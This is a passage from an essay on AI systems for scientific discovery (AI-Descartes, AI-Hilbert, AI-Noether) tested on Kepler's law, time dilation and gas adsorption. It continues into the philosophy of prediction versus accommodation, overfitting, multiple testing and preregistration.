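The distance from the data, ε, compares a candidate's predictions with the measurements. The distance from the theory, β, compares them with what the axioms imply. For a candidate *f*, the relative version of β is

β = max |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| / |*g*(*x*)|

where *g*(*x*) is the value that follows from the axioms, and the maximum is over all the points *x* in a chosen set *S*. For example, one of the program's formulas gives the Earth a year of 363.2 days. The axioms, with the team's values for the constants, give 365.1 days. The relative error at that point is 1.9/365.1, or about 0.005.

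The program can find the error without an explicit formula for *g*. The prover can only succeed or fail, so the program uses it to check whether the axioms guarantee an error below, say, 1 percent. It then tries larger or smaller bounds until it has found the error to within 0.0001 or reached a limit of 20 minutes.

If *S* contains only the measured points, β is not very informative. Accurate measurements already agree with a correct theory, so a formula close to the measurements will also be close to the theory. The IBM Research team therefore also calculated β over every combination of values within the range of the data. They then extended the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. If the error grew, they concluded that the formula's dependence on that variable was wrong.

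### Kepler's third law

The axioms for this test describe two bodies circling their common center of mass. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be their masses, *d*₁ and *d*₂ their distances from the center, *d* the distance between them, and *w* the rate at which they revolve, in radians per unit of time. The axioms are

*m*₁*d*₁ = *m*₂*d*₂ and *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂

*Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*² = *m*₂*d*₂*w*²

*p* = 2π/*w*

The middle line sets the gravitational force equal to the centrifugal force. (The team wrote it as three separate axioms.) The first line gives *d*₂ = *m*₁*d*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂). Substituting this into the second gives *w*² = *G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)/*d*³, and the period is therefore

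*p* = √(4π²*d*³ / (*G*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)))

For the eight planets of the solar system, the best candidate was *p* = √(0.1319*d*³), where *p* is the period in thousands of days and *d* is the distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. The formula omits the masses of the Sun and the planet. The Sun's mass is the same for every planet, and even Jupiter has only about a thousandth of it, so the effect of mass is hardly detectable in these data. The formula stays within about 0.5 percent of the theory throughout the range of the data, but the test with extended ranges showed that it fails for larger masses.

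Another dataset added 12 planets of other stars. One candidate for it was

*p* = √(*m*₁²*m*₂³/*d* + 0.1319*d*³/*m*₁)

This formula is within 17 percent of every measured period. Between the measured points, though, it can be wrong by a factor of more than 550, because its first term becomes very large for a heavy planet very close to its star, and the data included no such planet.

The most revealing results come from a few binary stars, pairs of stars that orbit each other. The two stars in each pair have similar masses, so both masses noticeably affect the period. In the team's units, the true law for the period is √(*d*³/(*m*₁ + *m*₂)).

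| Candidate for the period | Largest error on the data | Largest error against the theory, within the data's range | Variables handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*d*²*m*₁²) + 1/(*dm*₂²) − *m*₁³*m*₂² + √(0.4787*d*³/*m*₂ + *d*²*m*₂²) | 0.15% | Prover ran out of time | None |
| (√*d*³ + *m*₁³*m*₂/√*d*) / √(*m*₁ + *m*₂) | 0.31% | Prover ran out of time | None |
| √(*d*³/(0.9967*m*₁ + *m*₂)) | 0.53% | 0.20% | All three |

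The formula closest to the true law fits the data worst, so someone who chose by accuracy alone would have picked one of the wrong formulas. The candidate in the middle row is the true law with an extra term, *m*₁³*m*₂/√*d*. For these widely separated stars, the extra term changes the period by about 0.3 percent at most, and it improves the fit by fitting some of the measurement error. But for two Sun-like stars as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, it would double the period.

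This is good evidence for the team's main claim, but none of the candidates from any of the three datasets was strictly derivable from the theory. Even the best formula for binary stars has 0.9967 where the theory requires exactly 1. The team writes that the program rediscovered Kepler's law, meaning that it produced a close approximation and the theory helped them recognize it.

Theory may not always be necessary for this. PySR, a symbolic regression program that uses no axioms, listed the exact law among its candidates for the same binary stars. The team replies that such programs have no principled way to pick out the right candidate.

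### Time dilation

According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, a moving clock runs slow. If it moves at speed *v*, its rate changes by the fraction

√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) − 1

where *c* is the speed of light. The team used seven measurements from an experiment with very precise atomic clocks. The speeds ranged from 0.55 to 36.22 meters per second, and at the highest speed the clock lost about 7 parts in 10¹⁵.

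AI-Descartes found a low-speed approximation to Einstein's formula, not the formula itself. Its most useful candidate was −0.00563*v*², in parts per 10¹⁵. At everyday speeds Einstein's formula is almost exactly −*v*²/(2*c*²), or −0.00556*v*² in these units, so the program's constant was about 1 percent too large. The program could not have found the square root in the full formula from these measurements, because it makes a noticeable difference only at enormous speeds.

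The prover confirmed that this candidate stays within 2 percent of the theory between 37 meters per second, just above the highest measured speed, and 100 million meters per second, a third of the speed of light. Another candidate, *v*/(1 + 0.00689*v*) − *v*, fits the measurements better, but the prover could confirm the same accuracy for it only between 37 and 38 meters per second. Even the first candidate fails badly close to the speed of light, where it predicts that the clock loses about half its rate, although the clock should nearly stop.

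Some later accounts give the program too much credit. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) states that AI-Descartes recovered the time dilation equation, but the original team reported that they could not obtain it from the data. That team also tested whether the data could distinguish between theories. Their axioms describe a clock that ticks each time a pulse of light returns from a mirror. In a moving clock, the light follows a longer, slanted path, so if it always travels at *c*, each tick takes longer. The team replaced this assumption with a "Newtonian" one, in which the light gains speed from the clock, as a ball does when thrown from a moving cart. The light then travels at √(*c*² + *v*²), which exactly makes up for the longer path, and the moving clock keeps normal time.

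The prover found that the Newtonian axioms were consistent with one another, but every candidate differed from them by more than 1 part in 10¹⁵, even within the range of the data. The measurements were therefore evidence against the Newtonian assumption. A physicist could have seen this without a theorem prover, because the Newtonian axioms imply no slowing and the clocks slowed. The method would be more useful where the consequences of two theories are harder to see.

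### Gases on surfaces

Irving Langmuir's theory of adsorption describes how gas molecules stick to a surface. The surface has a fixed number of sites, *S*₀, each of which can hold one molecule. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure *p* and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites, *q*. When the two rates are equal,

*k*₁*p*(*S*₀ − *q*) = *k*₂*q*

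and solving for *q* gives

*q* = *S*₀*Kp* / (1 + *Kp*), with *K* = *k*₁/*k*₂

The values of *S*₀ and *K* depend on the gas, the surface and the temperature, so they do not follow from the axioms. Regression, however, produces formulas with specific numbers, so the IBM Research team replaced each number in a candidate formula with an unspecified positive constant. The prover then had to show that some choice of constants makes the formula follow from the axioms.

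The table shows two candidates for methane on mica and two for isobutane on silicalite, a porous mineral. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors.

| Gas | Candidate for *q* | Total error | Largest error | Result from the prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | *p* / (0.00927*p* + 0.0759) | 0.180 | 13% | Proved |
| Methane | (*p*² + 2*p* − 1) / (0.00888*p*² + 0.118*p*) | 0.063 | 5% | Ran out of time |
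| Isobutane | *p* / (0.709*p* + 0.157) | 0.968 | 51% | Proved |
| Isobutane | (1.74*p*² + 7.61*p*) / (*p*² + 9.29*p* + 0.129) | 0.112 | 10% | Ran out of time |

The provable formula for methane is Langmuir's equation in another form. The prover did not identify which constants work, but the team found by hand that 0.00927 corresponds to 1/*S*₀, so the surface can hold about 108 units of gas. The proof covers only the shape of the formula, and the numbers still depend on ten measurements.

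The other methane formula fits the data with about a third of the total error. The team writes that it is not derivable, although their table records only that the prover ran out of time. Simple arithmetic supports their claim, because below a pressure of about 0.41 the formula gives a negative amount of gas, and the axioms rule out negative amounts. Nobody could have learned this from the measurements, because the lowest measured pressure was 2.7.

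The method does less well on the isobutane data. The provable formula is wrong by up to 51 percent, while the formula on which the prover ran out of time fits far better. This second formula has the form of Langmuir's equation for a surface with two kinds of sites. The team derived that form by hand from a version of the axioms that allows two kinds.

The prover showed that a formula that fit the data poorly followed from a theory that was too simple for the material. The program returns a derivable candidate as its answer, so a user who had supplied only the one-site axioms would have had to rely on their own error limit to reject this one. Candidates therefore have to be judged against both theory and data, and the user has to decide how much error to accept.

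### The assumptions behind the method

The team assumes that the background theory is correct, consistent and complete, meaning that it contains every axiom needed to explain the phenomenon. If the theory is complete and consistent, exactly one function for the quantity in question follows from it, and the distance to theory has a clear meaning. The team lists the assumptions of completeness and correctness as limitations. Scientists working on an open problem often lack such a theory, which may be why the problem is still open.

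The team also found few axioms in a form a machine can use, and they considered existing tools for extracting them from textbooks and articles inadequate. They wrote out the axioms by hand for five formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The regression step found the right formula in each case. The prover derived all five, but four of them only after the team replaced the fitted numbers with unspecified constants.

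They also tested the regression step by itself on 81 formulas from the same lectures, with only ten slightly noisy data points for each. It found 49, compared with 40 for PySR. The 32 failures matter as much as anything the prover does, because theory can't be used to select the right formula if the regression never proposes it.

The prover, KeYmaera X, scales badly, and the time a proof takes is hard to predict from the size of the problem. Of the 14 candidates for adsorption that the team listed, it proved two, rejected three and ran out of time on nine, though these formulas contain only one variable and at most a few constants. It also doesn't show the steps of its proofs, which makes it harder for a scientist to learn anything from them beyond the result.

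### Searching data and theory together

In *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024), Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues trace one of these weaknesses to the fact that AI-Descartes lists its candidate formulas before it uses the theory. If the right formula is not on the list, as happened with time dilation, the program can only measure how far off the others are. Their program, AI-Hilbert, uses the theory during the search.

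AI-Hilbert requires both the axioms and the law to be polynomials, which are sums of products of whole-number powers, so that it can derive the law by algebra. Each axiom sets a polynomial equal to zero. Multiplying these polynomials by other polynomials and adding the results gives a total that, according to the axioms, must also be zero. The program looks for multipliers that cancel every unmeasured quantity from this total.

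The speed that an object needs to escape from a planet is a simple example. Let *m* be the object's mass, *v* its speed, *K* its kinetic energy and *U* its potential energy. The planet has mass *M* and radius *r*. In slightly simplified form, the axioms are

*K* − ½*mv*² = 0

*Ur* + *GMm* = 0

*K* + *U* = 0

Multiply the first by −2*r*, the second by −2 and the third by 2*r*, and add them. Both energies cancel, leaving

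*mv*²*r* − 2*GMm* = 0

so *v* = √(2*GM*/*r*), the textbook formula. The multipliers serve as a proof that anyone can check by doing the algebra, unlike the bare success or failure that KeYmaera X reports.

Given a complete theory, AI-Hilbert needs no data. It derived the formula for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. Two earlier data-driven programs had failed to find this formula. Writing out the equations took about four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving them took less than seven seconds.

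When the theory is incomplete, the program looks for a polynomial with a small weighted sum of two penalties, one for disagreement with the data and one for distance from what the axioms imply. The user chooses the weights. In a small example, Cory-Wright and colleagues tried to recover the law *x* = *y* from two axioms, *x*² + *y*² = 2 and *y* = *x*³, and up to four data points. With the axioms and a preference for simple formulas, the program needed one data point. With the axioms alone it needed two, and with neither it needed all four.

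They repeated the exercise with Kepler's law, using simulated data without noise. The program needed 71 data points with no axioms and 46 with four of the five, lacking only the one about the center of mass. It recovered the law exactly with that many points and failed with slightly fewer. The reduction is smaller than one might expect from adding four axioms. Evidently some axioms replace far more data than others, and how much an axiom replaces depends on which others the user already has.

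AI-Hilbert can also cope with some false axioms. The user limits how many axioms a derivation may use, and the program chooses the set whose consequences fit the data best. Cory-Wright and colleagues gave it the correct axioms for time dilation together with the Newtonian one, as well as the clock data. In six seconds it found

*c*²*f*² − *c*²*f*₀² + *f*₀²*v*² = 0

where *f* is the rate of the moving clock and *f*₀ that of the stationary one. This is equivalent to Einstein's formula, so AI-Hilbert succeeded where AI-Descartes had failed. But it had considerable help. The correct axiom was already on the list, and the researchers required the program to leave out either that axiom or its Newtonian rival. It had to decide which of two known suspects was guilty.

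In another test, the false axiom was one of AI-Descartes' candidates, a version of Kepler's law that ignores the planet's mass. AI-Hilbert discarded it and derived the full law using data from only four pairs of stars. This test is closer to a situation scientists often face, in which a familiar formula works well enough until someone examines cases where a neglected quantity matters.

Cory-Wright and colleagues report that AI-Hilbert recovered all 17 laws in a comparison, while AI-Descartes recovered 12. This is little evidence about which method is better, because AI-Hilbert had the axioms, whereas the researchers ran only the regression step of AI-Descartes, which used the data alone.

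The restriction to polynomials is a more serious limitation. Many theories involve rates of change, integrals or limits, and someone has to rewrite these as polynomials, which is not always easy. The program also had difficulty with more than 15 variables when the proofs required polynomials of degree 20 or more. AI-Descartes can propose formulas with logarithms and exponentials, although its prover may be of little use with them.

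### Looking for the missing axioms

Sometimes a formula is right but the theory is too weak to imply it. The AI-Descartes team suggested that abduction might supply the missing axioms. In September 2025, Srivastava and colleagues described AI-Noether, a program for this. It takes a set of axioms and a law that does not follow from them, all written as polynomial equations, and looks for another equation that, added to the axioms, would make the law derivable.

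Suppose the known axiom is *x*² = *ay*², and measurements have led to the law *b*²*x*² = *az*². Nobody can measure *y*, so regression cannot reveal how it is related to *z*. Multiplying the axiom by *b*² gives *b*²*x*² = *ab*²*y*², and comparing this with the law gives

*a*(*z*² − *b*²*y*²) = 0

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so *a* = 0, *z* = *by*, or *z* = −*by*. Adding any one of these to the axiom makes the law derivable. If *a* is the mass of a pendulum, a scientist can dismiss *a* = 0 immediately.

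AI-Noether does this for larger systems. It combines the axioms and the law into one system of equations, splits the solutions of that system into pieces that cannot be split further, and collects the equations that define each piece. It then adds these equations to the original axioms one at a time and keeps each one that allows the law to be derived.

In the test on Kepler's law, Srivastava and colleagues removed the axiom for gravitational force. The solutions split into four pieces. In three of them at least one mass is zero, which is of no interest. The program tested the equations from all four pieces, and the only one from which Kepler's law followed was

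(*d*₁ + *d*₂)²*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂

where *F* is the gravitational force. This is Newton's law of gravitation, and the program found it in a tenth of a second. Newton had also worked back from Kepler's third law, so the route is familiar even if the method of finding it is new.

Srivastava and colleagues removed 47 axioms, one at a time, from eight physical systems, and the program recovered 45 of them. Both failures came from a system describing how a magnetic field affects an electric current. When they removed two or three axioms at once from six of these systems, the program succeeded in only 37 of 100 cases. Some successes were partial. When they removed the balance of forces and the relation between frequency and period from the Kepler axioms, the program returned one equation that merged the two. That equation is enough to derive the law, but a physicist would still have to work out that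 it contains two separate ideas.

AI-Noether also corrected a false axiom. Srivastava and colleagues took the axioms for time dilation and replaced the one about the constant speed of light with the Newtonian one. The altered axioms agree with the time dilation law only for a clock that isn't moving. The program dropped each axiom in turn and found a usable repair only when it dropped the Newtonian one. Its proposals then included the constant speed of light, along with several variants. AI-Noether thus reconstructed an axiom that AI-Hilbert had needed on its list, but it had to start from the correct law of time dilation, which AI-Hilbert had found itself.

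AI-Noether avoids Frankfurt's objection that abduction cannot produce a new hypothesis, because its algebra generates the hypotheses. But it can combine only quantities that already appear in the system. In the Kepler test, gravitational force still appeared in another axiom, which set it equal to the centrifugal force. Hempel's doubt that a computer can introduce a concept its language lacks therefore still applies.

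The program also uses no measurements of its own. It takes the law as given, so if regression has produced a false law, the program may return axioms that imply it. The new axiom will often involve quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the force between two distant stars, so scientists have to test it by deriving another consequence and checking that.

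## Whether a hypothesis gains less support from the data that suggested it

A formula that a computer finds in a set of measurements will fit them, because the computer was searching for one that did. If a physicist had instead derived the same formula from theory before taking the same measurements, the fit would be identical. Many people would still be more impressed by the physicist, whose formula could have turned out to be wrong. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this reaction is justified.

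### Mill against Whewell

Whewell gave special weight to successful predictions, writing that hypotheses "ought to foretell phenomena which have not yet been observed" (quoted on Today in Science History). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. This goes too far. False theories sometimes predict well, as Earth-centered astronomy did for centuries. Popper preferred predictions for a more modest reason. Anyone can adjust a vague theory to fit what has already happened, as he thought the followers of Marx and Freud did, but a definite prediction may fail.

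Mill replied that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes explained that they might seem to matter because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason to believe it, so both that reason and the data support it. Keynes thought that if the hypothesis was only a lucky guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

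Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, seems to favor Mill. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*, it gives

odds of *H* after *E* = odds of *H* before *E* × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

If *H* starts at odds of 1 to 4 and *E* is eight times as probable if *H* is true as if *H* is false, the odds become 2 to 1. The calculation does not depend on when anyone thought of *H*, so two people who start with the same odds and assign the same probabilities to *E* must reach the same conclusion.

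Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, pointed out a gap in this argument. The fact that somebody predicted *E* is itself information, and Bayes' theorem allows it to count as further evidence. Maher illustrated this with two people and a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, reads back the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. The other writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The people Maher asked thought the first person's prediction for the last toss had a probability of around one half, and the second person's near one.

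They reasoned that the second person must have a reliable method. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right only about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. So even if only one person in a billion billion could foresee coin tosses, someone who got 99 right would almost certainly have that ability. Reading back 99 recorded tosses is no evidence of it, because anybody can do that.

The philosopher Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. It then hardly matters who predicted them, because the results show a pattern that will probably continue. Lange concluded that prediction helps when it gives people a reason to think that the items in an apparently arbitrary list are connected. By this standard, Kepler's third law loses little support from having been found in data, since six planets plainly follow one simple rule. A long formula with a special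 term for each planet that didn't fit would lose much more support.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published his first periodic table in 1869. He arranged the elements by atomic weight, lined up those with similar properties, and left gaps where no known element belonged. Chemists filled three of these gaps when they discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886.

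Maher argued that other chemists' reaction to Mendeleev's periodic table shows that they gave extra weight to prediction. They were skeptical in 1871, when the table covered 62 elements. Once two of the missing elements had been discovered, they expected the third, and in 1882 the Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal. Going from 62 elements to 64 adds very little evidence, so Maher thought the change in their attitude could only be explained by Mendeleev having predicted the last two.

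Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, checked the medal citation and found no mention of new elements. The citation praises the "marvellous regularity" among elements already known. The Royal Society also split the medal between Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had produced essentially the same table without predicting anything. Mendeleev's predictions also had mixed success, as the table of his predictions shows.

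| Mendeleev's prediction | What scientists found |
|---|---|
| An element like aluminium, with atomic weight 68 | Gallium, 69.7 |
| An element with atomic weight 45 | Scandium, 45.0 |
| An element like silicon, with atomic weight 70 (later 72) | Germanium, 72.6 |
| Gallium's melting point lies between those of aluminium and indium | It melts at about 30°C, lower than either |
| "Coronium", a new element | The evidence for it came from ionized iron |
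| "Newtonium", the substance of the ether that carries light, with atomic weight 0.17 | No such element exists |

Most of the failures came to light too late to influence anyone in 1882, but they do make the three famous successes less remarkable, because someone who makes many predictions will usually get some right. Still, someone who was only guessing would be very unlikely to come so close to the atomic weights of three elements and also describe many of their properties.

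The historian Stephen Brush searched chemistry journals and textbooks of the period for chemists' views of the periodic law. He concluded in 1996 that the law attracted little attention before the discovery of gallium, and that many chemists gave it more credit for a predicted element than for a known one. Yet he ranked the predictions third among their reasons for accepting the law, behind its description of the known elements and the corrections it had led to in accepted atomic weights. For example, Mendeleev had changed the atomic weight of beryllium, and other chemists later confirmed the change by studying a gaseous beryllium compound.

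These conclusions can both hold, although Scerri and Worrall consider them hard to reconcile. The three new elements could each count for more than an old one, while the 62 old ones count for more in total. However, Brush's figures are weak evidence that the new elements counted for more. Of 244 textbooks published from 1871 to 1890, 76 mentioned the periodic law, and only 43 of those mentioned the successful predictions. The proportion was higher in American and British textbooks from 1886 to 1890, at 20 out of 25. Mentioning a discovery is also a poor measure of how much it persuaded the textbook's author.

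Individual chemists are no easier to classify. In 1877 William Crookes wrote that the discovery of gallium showed the value of Mendeleev's theory, and he looked forward to the search for the element like silicon because of what it would reveal about the theory. In the same article, he wrote that the way known elements such as chlorine, bromine and iodine fitted into the arrangement gave it "powerful support".

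Scerri and Worrall's best argument starts from the fact that Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium with a spectroscope, without knowing of Mendeleev's prediction. He might just as easily have found it in 1868. Mendeleev would then have had to place it in his first table, and Scerri and Worrall call it "frankly bizarre" to suppose that it would have supported the table much less. They are right that the date of gallium's discovery cannot change what it shows about the elements. But Mendeleev drew up at least 65 versions of his table. Had he known about gallium, he could have preferred versions that fit it, and other chemists would have had to work out whether he had.

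### Facts that went into building the theory

John Worrall had argued since the 1970s that how much a fact supports a theory depends on whether a scientist used the fact to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. Philosophers call a fact *use-novel* if the scientist did not use it to build the theory. For instance, the shift in Mercury's orbit was already known, but it could fully support general relativity as long as Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it.

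Worrall's favorite contrast is between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's explanations of why the planets occasionally seem to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy put the Earth at the center and had each planet travel on a small circle whose center moves around a larger one. He had to take the speeds on these circles from the backward motion itself. Copernicus needed no such adjustment, because if the Earth and the other planets go around the Sun at different rates, the Earth will regularly overtake some of them, and they will appear to move backwards as it passes. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus's theory much more than Ptolemy's, though both men knew about it when they built their theories.

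Scientists often have good reason to use data in building a theory. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. For anyone who already accepts that light is a wave, the bands are excellent evidence for that wavelength. But they give no new reason to believe that light is a wave, because the physicist chose the wavelength to match them. If the same wavelength then yields the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory as well.

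Some philosophers have claimed that a hypothesis gets no support at all from data it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis. Deborah Mayo's counterexample is a teacher who calculates and announces the average of a class's test scores. The scores establish this claim beyond doubt, even though the teacher built it entirely from them. The teacher's method would have produced an average that fit any set of scores, but that average would always have been correct.

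Another objection is that Worrall makes the strength of evidence depend on what a scientist was thinking. He answers that it depends on whether anyone needed the fact to arrive at the theory, which is a matter of logic. This gives a sensible result for Kepler's third law. Someone who assumes that a planet's period is a power of its distance can calculate from Mars alone that the power is 1.5. The figures for Mercury, Venus, Jupiter and Saturn could each have failed to fit, so the fact that they do fit is real support, even if Kepler had all the figures in front of him. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account, properly analyzed, gives no scientific importance to timing either.

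The verdict is less clear if the person did not start by assuming a power law. Someone who tried hundreds of formulas and kept the one that fit all the planets used every planet to choose it.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggested that accommodation is a bad method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory will not fit the data perfectly. A scientist *overfits* by choosing a theory that fits the errors as well as the underlying pattern.

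Suppose that *y* is really equal to *x*, and that a scientist gets these slightly inaccurate readings.

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of *y* | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

The best straight line is *y* = 0.06 + 0.983*x*, which misses one of the readings by 0.23. A polynomial with powers up to *x*⁵ has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all six points. At *x* = 7 its value works out as

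6(5.9) − 15(4.9) + 20(4.2) − 15(3.1) + 6(1.8) − 1.1 = 9.1

although the true value is 7. The calculation multiplies the error in each reading by as much as 20. At *x* = 8 the polynomial gives 17.9. The line, which fits the readings less well, gives 6.94 and 7.92.

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data of the same kind. A *model* here is a family of formulas, such as all straight lines. Its score is

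log P(data if the best-fitting formula in the model is true) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable numbers. The first term measures fit, and subtracting *k* corrects for the fact that a more flexible model will fit better whether or not it is true.

If the errors in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the polynomial beats the line by 2.55 on fit. But it has six adjustable numbers to the line's two, so it takes a penalty of 4 and ends up 1.45 behind. If the scientist thought the instrument was more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the polynomial's advantage on fit would grow to 5.74 and it would win. The criterion therefore doesn't protect against overconfidence about the measurements. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Model Selection* that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the particular case, and the size of the errors is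 such a fact.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If they propose the same theory, or if other people can calculate the Akaike scores, it makes no difference which of them made the prediction. But if nobody knows how the two built their theories, Penny's success is a sign that she did not overfit, and there is no such sign for Annie. On this view, knowing that someone made a prediction is useful mainly to people who cannot inspect the theory and the data.

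Counting a model's adjustable numbers doesn't always reveal whether it overfits. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the finding that some machine-learning models fit noisy data exactly and still predict new cases well, contrary to a deep-seated intuition among statisticians. Testing these models on new data would show that they are good.

### Twenty tests at 5 percent

Choosing among many simple hypotheses can be as misleading as choosing one complicated one. Researchers often test a *null hypothesis*, for example that two traits are unrelated, and reject it if results as extreme as theirs would occur less than 5 percent of the time when it is true. Suppose that a researcher runs *m* independent tests and that every null hypothesis is true. The chance that all of them pass without a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

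1 − 0.95^*m*

This is 5 percent for one test, about 64 percent (1 − 0.358) for 20 tests, and over 99 percent for 100 tests.

Mayo's example is a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but it probably would have even if upbringing had no effect on any of the traits. A researcher can compensate for running many tests by requiring stronger evidence from each. With 20 tests, a threshold of 0.25 percent for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just under 5 percent.

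Rubin (2017) objects to counting all the hypotheses in a study and would count only the tests of the same null hypothesis. This is reasonable for someone who cares about nail biting in particular, since testing 19 other traits doesn't make that result more likely to be a false alarm. But a reader who hears about nail biting only because it gave the most striking of 20 results needs to know about the other 19.

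### Planned and unplanned tests

Readers often do not find out that a hypothesis was suggested by the data. Norbert Kerr, a social psychologist, named this problem in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. *The Costs of HARKing* compares this to a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes, and claims to be a good shot. Kerr suspected that the practice did more harm than good, but conceded that this was a question for research.

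The usual remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers file a public record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting or examining the data. Readers can then see which tests the researchers had planned, although they can still try other analyses.

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, argue that readers should not automatically trust planned tests more than exploratory ones. They accept that a result cannot give extra support to a hypothesis that relies on it. But a researcher may use one result to form a hypothesis and test it on a different result from the same study. A researcher may also find that a surprising result follows from an existing theory. They say such a result still counts in full, because the argument for expecting it does not rely on it. Readers can check this from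 the published argument, without knowing when anyone thought of it.

One of their examples is a study of whether men and women differ in self-esteem. The researcher preregisters a questionnaire with five items, then discovers that a wording mistake has made one of them unreliable. The unplanned comparison with the other four items is better than the planned comparison with all five. This argument is convincing if the researcher dropped the bad item before seeing how this would affect the result. If they knew that dropping it would produce a difference between men and women, a reader could reasonably wonder whether they would otherwise have noticed the mistake.

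The main weakness in Rubin and Donkin's case against preregistration is that the published argument doesn't show which other theories the researcher tried. A researcher who searches through a dozen vague theories can probably find one that implies almost any result. The argument from that theory may be valid even though it leaves out the other eleven. Rubin and Donkin reply that such an argument will do badly when readers compare it with better explanations, but readers can make that comparison only if they know the alternatives. However, Rubin and Donkin claim only that *some* unplanned tests are more convincing than some planned ones, and the questionnaire shows that they are right.

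Prediction can even be a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that a scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to falsify the data, whereas one who designs a hypothesis to fit the data has no need to. He thinks prediction can still have advantages. The risk of falsification matters most in politically contested fields such as climate science, where critics may distrust the data.

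### A formula chosen from millions

A symbolic regression program can consider millions of formulas in one run. If a million of them are false, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the data acceptably by accident, about a thousand false formulas will fit. The Akaike criterion does not correct for this, at least when applied only to the winning formula. A formula with two adjustable numbers loses 2 points whether it was the only one the program tried or the best of a million.

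*Held-out data*, which the researcher sets aside before the search begins, are a better safeguard. If a false formula would fit these data one time in a thousand, and the researcher settles on a single formula before testing it on them, the chance of a false formula passing is the same however many formulas the program tried earlier. But a researcher who tests all thousand survivors on the held-out data should expect about one of them to pass by luck. Someone who changes the program's settings after each failure and tests again is also using the held-out data to choose the formula. Preregistration can help here too, if researchers record the permitted operators, the limit on complexity, the rule for picking a winner and the division of the data before they run the program.

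The choice of held-out data also matters. In the worked example above, the polynomial gives 3.71 at *x* = 3.5, where the true value is 3.5. A held-out reading there might not have shown that the polynomial was wrong, because some of the original readings were off by about as much, but a reading at *x* = 7 would have. Researchers who pick held-out points at random will mostly get points in the middle of the range, so they should also set aside the largest or most unusual cases if they want to use the formula beyond what they have measured.

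A check against theory can also reduce the number of accidental fits. If only one in 10,000 of the false formulas agrees with the background theory, the expected number of accidental fits falls from 1,000 to 0.1. And if a formula follows from axioms that scientists accepted on other grounds, nobody needed the new data to arrive at it. By Worrall's standard, the data then support it as much as if someone had predicted them. This is the best argument for AI-Descartes's approach.

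The argument fails if researchers choose or repair the axioms to suit the formula, because the axioms then depend on the same data. It is also weaker for any numbers in the formula that come from the data, as the wavelength of sodium light does. The axioms may also be wrong for the case being studied, as they were when AI-Descartes proved a badly fitting formula for isobutane. If the few available measurements had agreed with that formula, the proof would have made a false result look secure, and only further measurements could have shown the error. A check against theory can therefore replace new data only where scientists have already tested the theory on very similar cases.

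## What a deduction from established theory shows about a discovery

A formula that follows from a theory is true if the theory is true. Proving that it follows adds no evidence for the theory, so the proof supports the formula only as far as the axioms are justified. For example, AI-Descartes found a valid proof of an isobutane formula that fit the data badly, but the axioms were too simple for the material.

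Probability makes this limit exact. Suppose that axioms *A* imply a formula *F*. Then *F* is true whenever *A* is, so

P(*F*) ≥ P(*A*)

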